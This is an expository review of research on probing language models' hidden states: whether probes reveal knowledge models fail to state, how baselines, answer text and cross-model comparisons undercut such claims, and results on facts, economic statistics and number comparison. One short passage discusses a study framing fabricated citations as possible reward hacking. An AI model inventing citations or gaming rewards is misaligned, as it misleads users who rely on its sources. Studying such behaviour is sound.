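A probe's final accuracy does not show how hard it was to learn to predict the labels from the hidden states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difficulty by treating probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has their labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

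In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block, and p_i as the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

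Each wrong or uncertain prediction costs extra bits, so a probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. Here are two imaginary probes for 1,600 yes/no labels that end up equally good:

| Block | Labels | Bits per label, fast learner | Bits per label, slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
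| Total bits | 1,600 labels | 410 | 720 |

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a network with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was fairly similar on the real tags (97.5%) and the random ones (91.9%), but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, or about 0.10 and 0.56 bits per label. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. A different code, which includes the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar results. Rankings by code length stayed stable when they changed the probe's size or random seed, whereas rankings by accuracy sometimes reversed.

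A short code therefore shows that the label is easy to learn from the hidden states, but not that the model's training made it easy, because the label may already be easy to learn from the input text.

### A test that gives no correct answers

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use no correct labels. They train a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. But they assign the rewards at random, so the rewards give no information about which answers are correct. If accuracy on arithmetic problems still rises, they argue, the ability must already have been dormant in the model.

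They trained two copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more task-focused text. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier copy, the average gain over 16 runs was 0.6 percentage points for the earlier copy and 4.5 for the later one. With answers written by the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

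The difference between the copies is evidence about the models, since the training material was the same. But the procedure changes the model, so it measures what further training could bring out, not what a particular hidden state contains. The more striking results, such as a rise from 13.5% to 80%, are also the best of many runs. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, which brings back some of the information that the random rewards excluded.

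### Text, word vectors and untrained models

A simpler approach is to train the same kind of predictor on something other than the model's hidden states, using the same labels and data split. The hidden states' contribution is the amount by which the probe outperforms this baseline.

The simplest baseline uses only the text of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with this kind of baseline for several labels. Hidden states predicted whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended with 98.2% accuracy, but text features alone reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because the year in the question is nearly enough to determine the label. In predicting whether the model's answer would be correct, hidden states beat the best baseline by at most about 3 percentage points, and they did worse than that baseline on obscure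 questions. They helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, where they beat TF-IDF, a weighted word count, by 7.4 points.

The paper explains this difference well. The model itself computes the decision to refuse, so some trace of it must exist in the hidden states. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, which the model may not represent. However, the correctness baseline was hard to beat because it included each question's category, which already accounted for most of the difference in difficulty.

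Text baselines sometimes fall well short of probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes identified the disguised property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings. Tests with misleading wording are more informative than a high score on ordinary text.

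Input word vectors and untrained models give a finer breakdown. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. These are the probes' accuracies, with the length of the online code in brackets:

| Task | Word vectors only | Random layers | Trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462 kilobits) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
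| Type of phrase | 75.9% (1,149) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
| Relation between two marked words | 55.8% (15.9) | 69.1% (11.8) | 75.2% (8.8) |

Random layers help because they mix the vectors of neighbouring words, which lets the probe see some context. This mixing accounts for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that separate ELMo's first layer from its word vectors on parts of speech, but only 1.7 of 10.5 points on types of phrase, where most of the improvement comes from training. The 97.8% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo's layers have learned than the 86.4% accuracy on types of phrase.

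*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether answers will be correct in models that run the same layers repeatedly. When it combined a few surface features with 24,576 hidden dimensions in one probe, the surface features received almost no weight, and the probe did no better than one using hidden states alone. It therefore compressed the hidden states before adding the surface features. Log-probabilities and question features together gave an AUC of 0.681, and hidden states alone gave 0.683. Hidden states still added about 0.05 to the AUC of a baseline that included the question features, so predictors with about the same accuracy can use partly different information.

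### Another model's hidden states

Text features such as word counts may be too crude a baseline for a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and the probe may simply be measuring this difficulty, which another language model can estimate as well as the probe does but word counts cannot.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems, using three models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, to predict whether Qwen would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Qwen's hidden states at the end of the question and others on the hidden states that Llama and Gemma computed for the same question. They also tried a text-embedding model in place of Llama or Gemma.

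On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no general advantage over other models' hidden states in predicting whether its answers would be correct. Gemma's had a small advantage on factual questions, but when predicting whether the other models would be correct, Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best of those taken from a different model. This suggests that they represent questions better in general, rather than containing special information about Gemma.

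However, the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A sign in Llama's hidden states that Llama is about to fail will therefore usually predict Qwen's failure too. This overlap could hide a signal specific to each model. Ashuach and colleagues took the same probes, trained on all questions, and tested them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Each model's own hidden states then gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but still gave no advantage in mathematics.

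They put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is a share of the room left for improvement:

(AUC_own − AUC_other) / (1 − AUC_other)

The differences in plain AUC are small. With the larger Qwen-3-32B added as a competitor, the three original models had advantages of 0.015 to 0.034 on the factual question sets, averaged over layers. Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap between the other model's AUC and a perfect score. This implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own, so neither probe did much better than guessing on these questions. At the best layer, the advantage was 0.081. Across the factual sets, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from around layer 10 to 15, which would fit a signal from each model's recall of facts.

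The choice of test questions may also exaggerate the difference. On these questions, the other model is right exactly when the first model is wrong, so any sign in the other model's hidden states that it will succeed pushes the prediction in the wrong direction. The gap is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, since a signal about difficulty alone would affect both probes alike. But the gap does not measure how much the model's own states would add on ordinary questions, and on the full test sets they added almost nothing.

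The mathematical result is stronger for MATH, which left over 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models, than for GSM1K, which left 142 to 216.

Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by its names and nouns, and trained new probes on the model's hidden states for this text. On the factual sets, the new probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' lead over guessing. Much of what probes pick up about correctness therefore seems to be whether a question concerns familiar things. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the new probes did no better than chance.

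### When the model has already written its answer

If a probe reads hidden states recorded after the model has written an answer, its success may come from information in the answer itself. Villuri and colleagues examined this case separately from their yes/no test of logical conclusions. They had models write the conclusions in their own words and trained probes to predict which were correct. They then trained another predictor on ten visible features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness.

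In a transfer test with labels from an automatic keyword comparison, the ten visible features reached an AUC of 0.870 and the hidden states 0.856. Villuri and colleagues then had two large language models judge the answers, and the two judges agreed in at least 99% of cases. With the judges' labels, the visible features scored 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the hidden states. Using both together brought no improvement, because the models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone can see from the text.

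The keyword labels had also created a false signal. They marked 15.7% of answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under the strict judgement. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on features such as its length, so a probe can predict the label from any hidden state that reflects length, even if that state doesn't reflect correctness. Testing on new problems does not reveal the error, because the same relationship holds there. Before the model started its answer, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness better than any hidden-state probe in the transfer test.

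Villuri and colleagues caution that this does not show the hidden states to be empty. Their models made obvious errors, and ten simple features would probably do much worse on a model that writes fluent, complete and wrong conclusions. An equal or better baseline also does not prove that the probe was using the same features, as the looped models show. But the audit does undermine the inference that a successful probe has found something the model did not output. If the text of an answer already reveals that it is wrong, a probe that predicts the error is not evidence of a gap between what the model represents and what it outputs. Villuri and colleagues therefore restricted the answer to a single word in their main experiment, where a measure of word overlap reached an AUC of only 0.759, far below the probe's.

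## Do models know facts that they fail to state?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7b-instruct, a post-trained model with 7 billion parameters, the same question 30 times: which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000? The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. They then scored the answers with a probe, and "Blaenavon" got the highest score.

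A random pick from the 30 answers would be right one time in 30, so a single example is weak evidence, but Orgad and colleagues found many such questions. A follow-up study by an overlapping group reported more extreme cases, in which models never stated the fact in 1,000 attempts.

### Probing the answer's own tokens

Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, with answers in free text. In an answer such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens. They used another language model to find these tokens and probed the hidden state at the last one.

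They compared the probe with scores from the model's own output. One is the lowest logit of any token in the exact answer. Another is P(True), for which a second prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True". These are some of the AUCs for Mistral-7b-instruct:

| Score | Trivia questions | Pronoun questions | Arithmetic problems |
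|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probe results depend heavily on which token is probed, so studies that probed only the end of a response probably underestimated how much information was available. How much the probe outperforms the output also depends on the model. For Llama-3-8b-instruct on the same trivia questions, the lowest logit scored 0.79 and the probe scored 0.83.

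Probes trained on one dataset did much worse on others. Orgad and colleagues scored transfer by the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which cannot fall below 0.5. Most scores on other datasets were above 0.5, which is therefore weak evidence of transfer. When they subtracted the score obtained by using the lowest logit as the predictor, little remained, except between similar tasks such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, instead of one general signal of truth.

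In a newer test, a probe for true statements did not transfer to citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements, which reached an AUC of 0.947 on held-out statements of the same kind. It scored 0.434 at telling real citations from invented ones, where chance is 0.5, and the corresponding probe scored no higher than 0.528 at any of the 33 layers. The paper notes that the hidden states may still contain a signal about invented citations that a probe for true statements does not detect.

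### Letting the probe choose the answer

A probe that can tell right answers from wrong ones should be able to improve a model's accuracy by choosing among several of its answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and took the one the probe scored highest. On the trivia questions, this gave Mistral-7b-instruct an accuracy of 71%, compared with 63% for greedy decoding and 67% for taking the most frequent of the 30 answers.

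The largest gains came from questions like the one about the Welsh town, where a single wrong answer made up at least half of the samples but the right one appeared at least once. The probe chose correctly for 53% of these, compared with 11% for greedy decoding. Any method that sometimes departs from the most frequent answer will gain on questions selected because that answer is wrong, but a random pick was right for only 15%. Such a method will also lose accuracy where the most frequent answer is right. On questions that the model answered correctly most of the time but not always, the probe was right for 89% and the most frequent answer for 99%.

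The base version of Mistral-7B shows much less of this. On the trivia questions, the probe chose the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 63% for greedy decoding and 65% for choosing the most frequent answer.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

These experiments leave open what it means for a model to know a fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) propose a definition in *Inside-Out*. They think a single answer is a poor test, because it can change with the wording of the question or the way the program picks tokens. A model that answers "NYC" may also fail to rate "New York City" as correct. Their definition is therefore based on how a score ranks all plausible answers to a question.

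Let S(q, a) be any score for answer a to question q that uses information from the model. Pair every correct answer a with every plausible incorrect answer ã, and call the set of pairs Ω. Then

K(q) = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, averaged over different wordings of the question if there are several. K* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so it marks perfect knowledge of the fact.

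K resembles an AUC computed separately for each question, except that ties count as failures. A score that is high for all answers to easy questions and low for all answers to hard ones could have a good AUC over a whole dataset, but this would not raise K, which only compares answers to the same question.

An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. An internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than a margin Δ:

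mean K(internal) > max over external scores of mean K + Δ

Gekhman and colleagues set Δ by a test of statistical significance. They compared one internal score, a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer, with three external ones. The first is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(a | q) = Π P(a_i | q, a_1 … a_(i−1))

Long answers have more factors below 1, so the second score adjusts for length by taking the n-th root of this product for an answer of n tokens. The third score is P(True). Their version of the prompt offers "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and the score is the probability of "A" under a softmax over only these two letters.

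### The Volvo B58

One question put to Gemma-2-9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. With two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, there are eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to rank.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
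| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Ranked by probability, "Volvo Buses" comes last, so all four of its pairs are in the wrong order. "Volvo" ranks below only "BMW", so three of the eight pairs are in the right order and K is 3/8. Adjusting for length makes the ranking worse here. The adjusted scores appear to be the square root of the probability for "Volvo" (√0.012 ≈ 0.110) and the cube root for "BMW Group" (∛0.0015 ≈ 0.114), which puts the wrong answer just above the right one.

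P(True) does better because it puts "Volvo Buses" near the top. "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" beats two, so P(True) ranks 5 of the 8 pairs correctly. The probe ranks all eight correctly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 50%, so a 50% cutoff would reject all six candidates.

The example shows how to compute K, but it is weak evidence of knowledge because an answer that repeats a word from the question would also win all eight pairs. The case for hidden knowledge depends on the full set of questions, from which Gekhman and colleagues removed any question that contained its complete correct answer.

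### The full experiment

The questions come from entries in the database Wikidata and ask about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Such questions usually have one correct answer that is hard to guess. The test set had about 1,700 questions for each of three post-trained models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

For each question, they generated one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the one in Wikidata. For 64% of the questions, the Wikidata answer was not among the samples, so they added it to the candidates. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which all samples were correct, since there were no wrong answers to rank against the correct ones.

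Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. They left out questions that the model had answered incorrectly because a probe trained on a mixture might learn to detect whether the model is familiar with a question, which would not help it rank answers to the same question.

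The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, as 0.7 is to 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. K* gave the same ordering in every case.

P(True) was always the best external score, and it is why the gap was small in Llama, where the other two did much worse. So even without a probe, the answers a model is likely to produce differ from those it accepts when someone proposes them.

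### Correct answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never generated the Wikidata answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also found that 7.2% of the questions met a stricter set of conditions: no sampled answer was correct in any wording, the Wikidata answer had a probability below 1%, and K was 1.

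The probabilities must be much lower than 1%. An answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from a set of 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 tries, and an answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing about once in 20.

Chance is unlikely to explain the probe's success either. The spouse questions in the study had over 311,000 wrong answers in total, more than 200 per question. A random ranking of one right answer and 200 wrong ones would put the right one first only about 0.5% of the time.

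However, "never" applies to one wording of each question and one instruction. Gekhman and colleagues say that they did not optimise the instruction and that a better one might have improved the answers considerably. (Whether training can leave a fact memorised but out of reach of any question is a separate matter.)

Asking repeatedly can also bring out rare answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to list theorems and estimated how many more would appear with further requests. Their method comes from ecology, where it predicts the number of species that a survey has missed. If n₁ items have appeared once, n₂ twice and so on, another survey of the same size should add about n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − … new ones. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version to extrapolate to 100 times as many responses. They verified 702 theorems that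 GPT-4o had named and estimated a total of 1,189. They write that models typically express 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, although for theorems the share was above 50% in seven of the nine models. Their estimate covers knowledge that more sampling would reveal. Gekhman and colleagues make a stronger claim, because their questions asked for the specific fact each time.

Hidden knowledge has limited practical use when the right answer is missing from the samples. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Taking the most probable of the 1,000 samples gave 22.3%, and using the probe to select one gave 23.7%. The reported 12% gain is the probe's relative improvement over greedy decoding, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Adding the Wikidata answer whenever it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

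A perfect chooser would have reached 44.3% without any added answers, so the probe failed to pick an available correct answer for about a fifth of the questions. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which are expected in 1,000 attempts. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe's choices (from 22.7% to 23.7%), while Llama had the smallest gap and rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. This can happen because K counts every pair of answers ranked in the right order, while choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first.

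### Is the comparison fair?

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every external score. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, after early trials in which asking the models for numerical ratings worked poorly. They therefore measured the gap only against those three, and a better external score could shrink it.

The more serious imbalance is that the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled pairs, while P(True) used none. A fairer comparison would be with a small predictor trained on the same pairs, using the three external scores and simple features such as answer length. The different prompts do not explain the gap, since a probe of the hidden states from the P(True) prompt did about equally well. A threshold offset alone cannot explain it either, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves K unchanged.

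The judge seems a smaller problem. From a manual check of 1,080 of its decisions, the paper estimates that it is more than 99% accurate. That figure makes the judge look better than it is, because most candidates are obviously wrong. Depending on the kind of question, up to 9% of the answers that counted as correct were wrong. One such error is enough to turn K* from 1 to 0, but it should usually lower the scores of all methods. It would favour the probe only if the probe had learned the judge's mistakes, but the probe's correct training examples were taken from exact matches with Wikidata, not from the judge's decisions.

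Those exact matches create a different risk, which is that the probe may give higher scores to names in Wikidata's form whether or not they are correct. In training, every correct example was a name as written in Wikidata, and every wrong one was a high-temperature sample. In the test, the added answers were again Wikidata names, competing with wrong answers that the model had sampled. A probe that favored Wikidata's form would rank many of the added answers first. Adding wrong names from Wikidata as well, such as the correct answer to another question of the same kind, would test for this. The published design adds only the correct answer, and the rise from 23.7% to 32.0% depends entirely on these additions.

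Another useful control would be to rank the same candidates with a probe on a different model's hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues compared models in this way, but only to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly.

### Recall or truth?

Even a probe that reliably picks right answers may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, true or false.

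Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it reflects a strong association, because Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts. If the model completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland", the answer is probably a guess.

Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers to 12,293 factual prompts into these two types. They blocked attention from the subject's tokens, in this case the name, and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each type of error:

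| Predictor | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The predictor in the last row uses only how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and nothing from the model. It does almost as well as the probe on unassociated errors, so much of what such a probe detects could be the subject's obscurity. The probe does much worse on associated errors.

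Cheang and colleagues found the same division when they trained Llama to refuse questions. After training on questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors. This was about the same as its refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors to only 33%.

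This is strong evidence against treating a probe as a general detector of false statements, but hidden states may still contain information about truth beyond recall. An AUC of 0.69 is well above guessing, and neither popularity nor the answer's probability can explain it. The two groups are also similar partly because Cheang and colleagues called an error associated only if it depended on the subject at least as strongly as correct answers do on average.

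The objection affects the two earlier studies differently. Orgad and colleagues measured AUC across many questions, so their probes could score higher by detecting familiar subjects. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, where familiarity with the subject would raise every answer's score. Their probe could still be ranking answers by how strongly the model associates them with the subject. But the wrong answers in the comparison came from the model itself, which presumably produced many of them because of such associations. Settling the matter would require computing K separately for associated and unassociated wrong answers.

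Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states had a small advantage on factual questions. This partly answers the objection, because the fame of a question's subject could not produce the advantage alone. But they attribute the advantage to the recall of facts, which fits the view of Cheang and colleagues just as well.

### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters, because sampling and judging so many answers takes a lot of compute. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Ye and colleagues could confirm that a fact was in it. For their rare facts, they chose names that appear exactly once in the text. They report that linear probes separated these facts with a score of 84%, while the models expressed only 54% in their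 answers, and that the gap was smaller in larger models.

In their results for web-based questions, which also cover common facts, the gap between the probe and the answers narrowed as the models got larger. The probe scored 83.3% and the answers 70.1% for the smallest model, compared with 78.3% and 80.2% for the largest. The answers were multiple-choice, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the trend is clear enough.

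The larger models were also much better at judging their own answers when asked. On academic questions about material from the training text, 28.0% of these judgements were right at 7 billion parameters, 62.5% at 13 billion and 83.8% at 32 billion. The smallest model had answered 75.5% of these questions correctly, so it would have scored 24.5% by rejecting every answer, and it apparently rejected nearly all of them. P(True) relies on the same kind of self-assessment. If it improves as quickly with size, the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found could be much smaller in larger models. Villuri and colleagues saw a similar gap shrink in their logic test, where the probe's lead over the logit margin fell from 0.076 in AUC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion.

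Outside researchers can usually see only the text that commercial models produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses 4 million responses from 13 models to estimate which facts each model has stored and which of those it can recall. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark, and many of the models' errors were failures to recall a stored fact. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered a substantial share of these facts. Facts recovered this way are less hidden than a fact missing from 1,000 samples, but recovering them doesn't require access to hidden states.

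## What else can be read from hidden states more accurately than from answers?

In the factual experiments, the correct answers were names that the model had probably seen in its training text. Researchers have also compared probes with the model's answers on economic estimates, number comparisons, counting and the model's own next steps, where there may be no stored answer to recall. The probe is usually more accurate, often by a wide margin. As in the factual experiments, though, part of that margin may arise because only the probe was trained on the correct labels.

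### Economic statistics

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tested whether language models can supply regional and company statistics. They gave the post-trained Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number it wrote. They also fitted a ridge regression to predict the statistic from the hidden state at the sentence's last token, in layer 25 of 32. The data covered 46 variables for US counties, German and UK districts, EU regions and US listed companies. When splitting the data into training and test sets, they kept all counties of a state together.

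Their main measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Variable | Regression on hidden states | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.70 | 0.41 |
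| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Total assets, US companies | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Life expectancy, EU regions | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The regression had a higher Spearman correlation than the written answers for 39 of the 46 variables. Spearman correlation ignores units and scale, so the regression's higher correlations cannot have come just from learning the right range. The written answers did best on common statistics, and for many large counties the model wrote the exact population, which the regression never did. On less common statistics, the model kept writing the same few values.

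With only 25 labelled examples, the predictor's correlation was on average 5 percentage points higher than that of the written answers. With the full training data, the average difference was 16 points in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

For most variables, a regression on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 32B was more accurate than both that model's answers and those of QwQ-32B, a model built on it that reasons in writing. QwQ-32B used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the original model. It did much better on the three county statistics that the original model had handled worst, but not consistently elsewhere.

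### A stored number or a new estimate?

A regression can predict a statistic that the model has never computed. Suppose a hidden state encodes how rural a county is and how many tourists visit it. Both are related to the number of businesses per person, so a regression can learn from examples how to weight them to predict that number.

Several results suggest that this is mostly what happened. Buckmann and colleagues also tried prompts with only a name and a year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". The regression then did somewhat worse for regions but equally well for most company variables. Since these prompts didn't mention debt, for example, the hidden states could not have contained the model's answer about a company's debt.

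If the model encoded its estimates in a common format, a predictor trained on some statistics should also read others. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on all variables of a dataset except one and tested it on the one left out. It usually did worse than the model's written answers. A network trained on unemployment in the UK and Europe to predict US unemployment also did not beat the written answers on average.

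Adding the model's own written estimates as labels for the missing variable improved the network. It then beat those estimates by 7.2 points on average, although it had no true values for that variable. The written estimates are noisy, and a network that fits many of them can average out some of the noise. However, the network had also trained on the true values of the same counties' other statistics, so the gain may not come from the hidden states alone.

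There is also evidence that a predictor trained on a model's written text can do as well as one trained on its hidden states, given the same labels. Buckmann and colleagues describe an earlier study by Li and others (2024), who asked a model to name features relevant to a regional statistic and write down their values. A predictor trained on these values did about as well as a linear model trained on the hidden states. The model could therefore put the useful information into text, but it did not combine that information well when answering directly.

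The regression is still useful for filling gaps in data. Buckmann and colleagues hid some known values and used standard methods to estimate them from the remaining statistics. When they added 25 numbers summarising the hidden state for each county's name, the average error fell by 14%. They also trained the regression on the 51 values for US states (including Washington, D.C.) and applied it to counties. Its estimates were more accurate than the written answers for most variables, but worse than random guessing for population.

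### The size of numbers

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The prompt contains everything needed for the answer. The models always answered correctly when both numbers were in the same notation but did poorly when only one was in scientific notation.

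To find out whether the models represent the size of a number, Yuchi and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the hidden state at its last token. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number to base 2, so that equal errors correspond to equal percentages. They convert the median error to a percentage as

relative error = 2^(median |prediction − log₂ x|) − 1

For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 0.033, or 2.3%, on short synthetic questions. For numbers in scientific papers it was about 0.25, or 19.06%, and the regression explained only half of the variance. The low error on synthetic questions also depends on their fixed format. A regression trained only on ordinary notation explained 56% of the variance for scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for ordinary notation. A single regression trained on both explained over 99.8%.

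An error of 2.3% is too large to tell 570 from 580, which differ by less than 2%. So Yuchi and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression to predict which number was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question. In four of the seven models, it was much better than comparing two predicted sizes, and they presume that these models had carried out the comparison internally. The table gives accuracy on 1,600 new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time:

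| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| Average of all seven | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% |

The low scores in the first column are partly due to the prompt, which contained one worked example. Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer, even when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. All models improved with up to five examples, but they still did no better than chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other. GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model whose hidden states are not public, scored 94.2% with one example.

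The last column is the fairest comparison, because the models had trained on the same 8,000 pairs as the probe. The average gap shrinks from 39 points to 5, and Llama-3.1's answers become more accurate than its probe. The comparison is still not exact, because training the model adjusts far more weights than fitting a probe and also changes the hidden states. When Yuchi and colleagues added the probe's own error to the training objective, the average accuracy of the answers rose to 94.8%.

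### Repetitions in a video

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked models that take video as well as text how many times an action repeats in a clip. They cut 32,233 clips from exercise videos, each with an exact number of repetitions from 1 to 20. They also made 10,000 synthetic four-second clips in which, for example, a disc flashes or a pendulum swings a set number of times.

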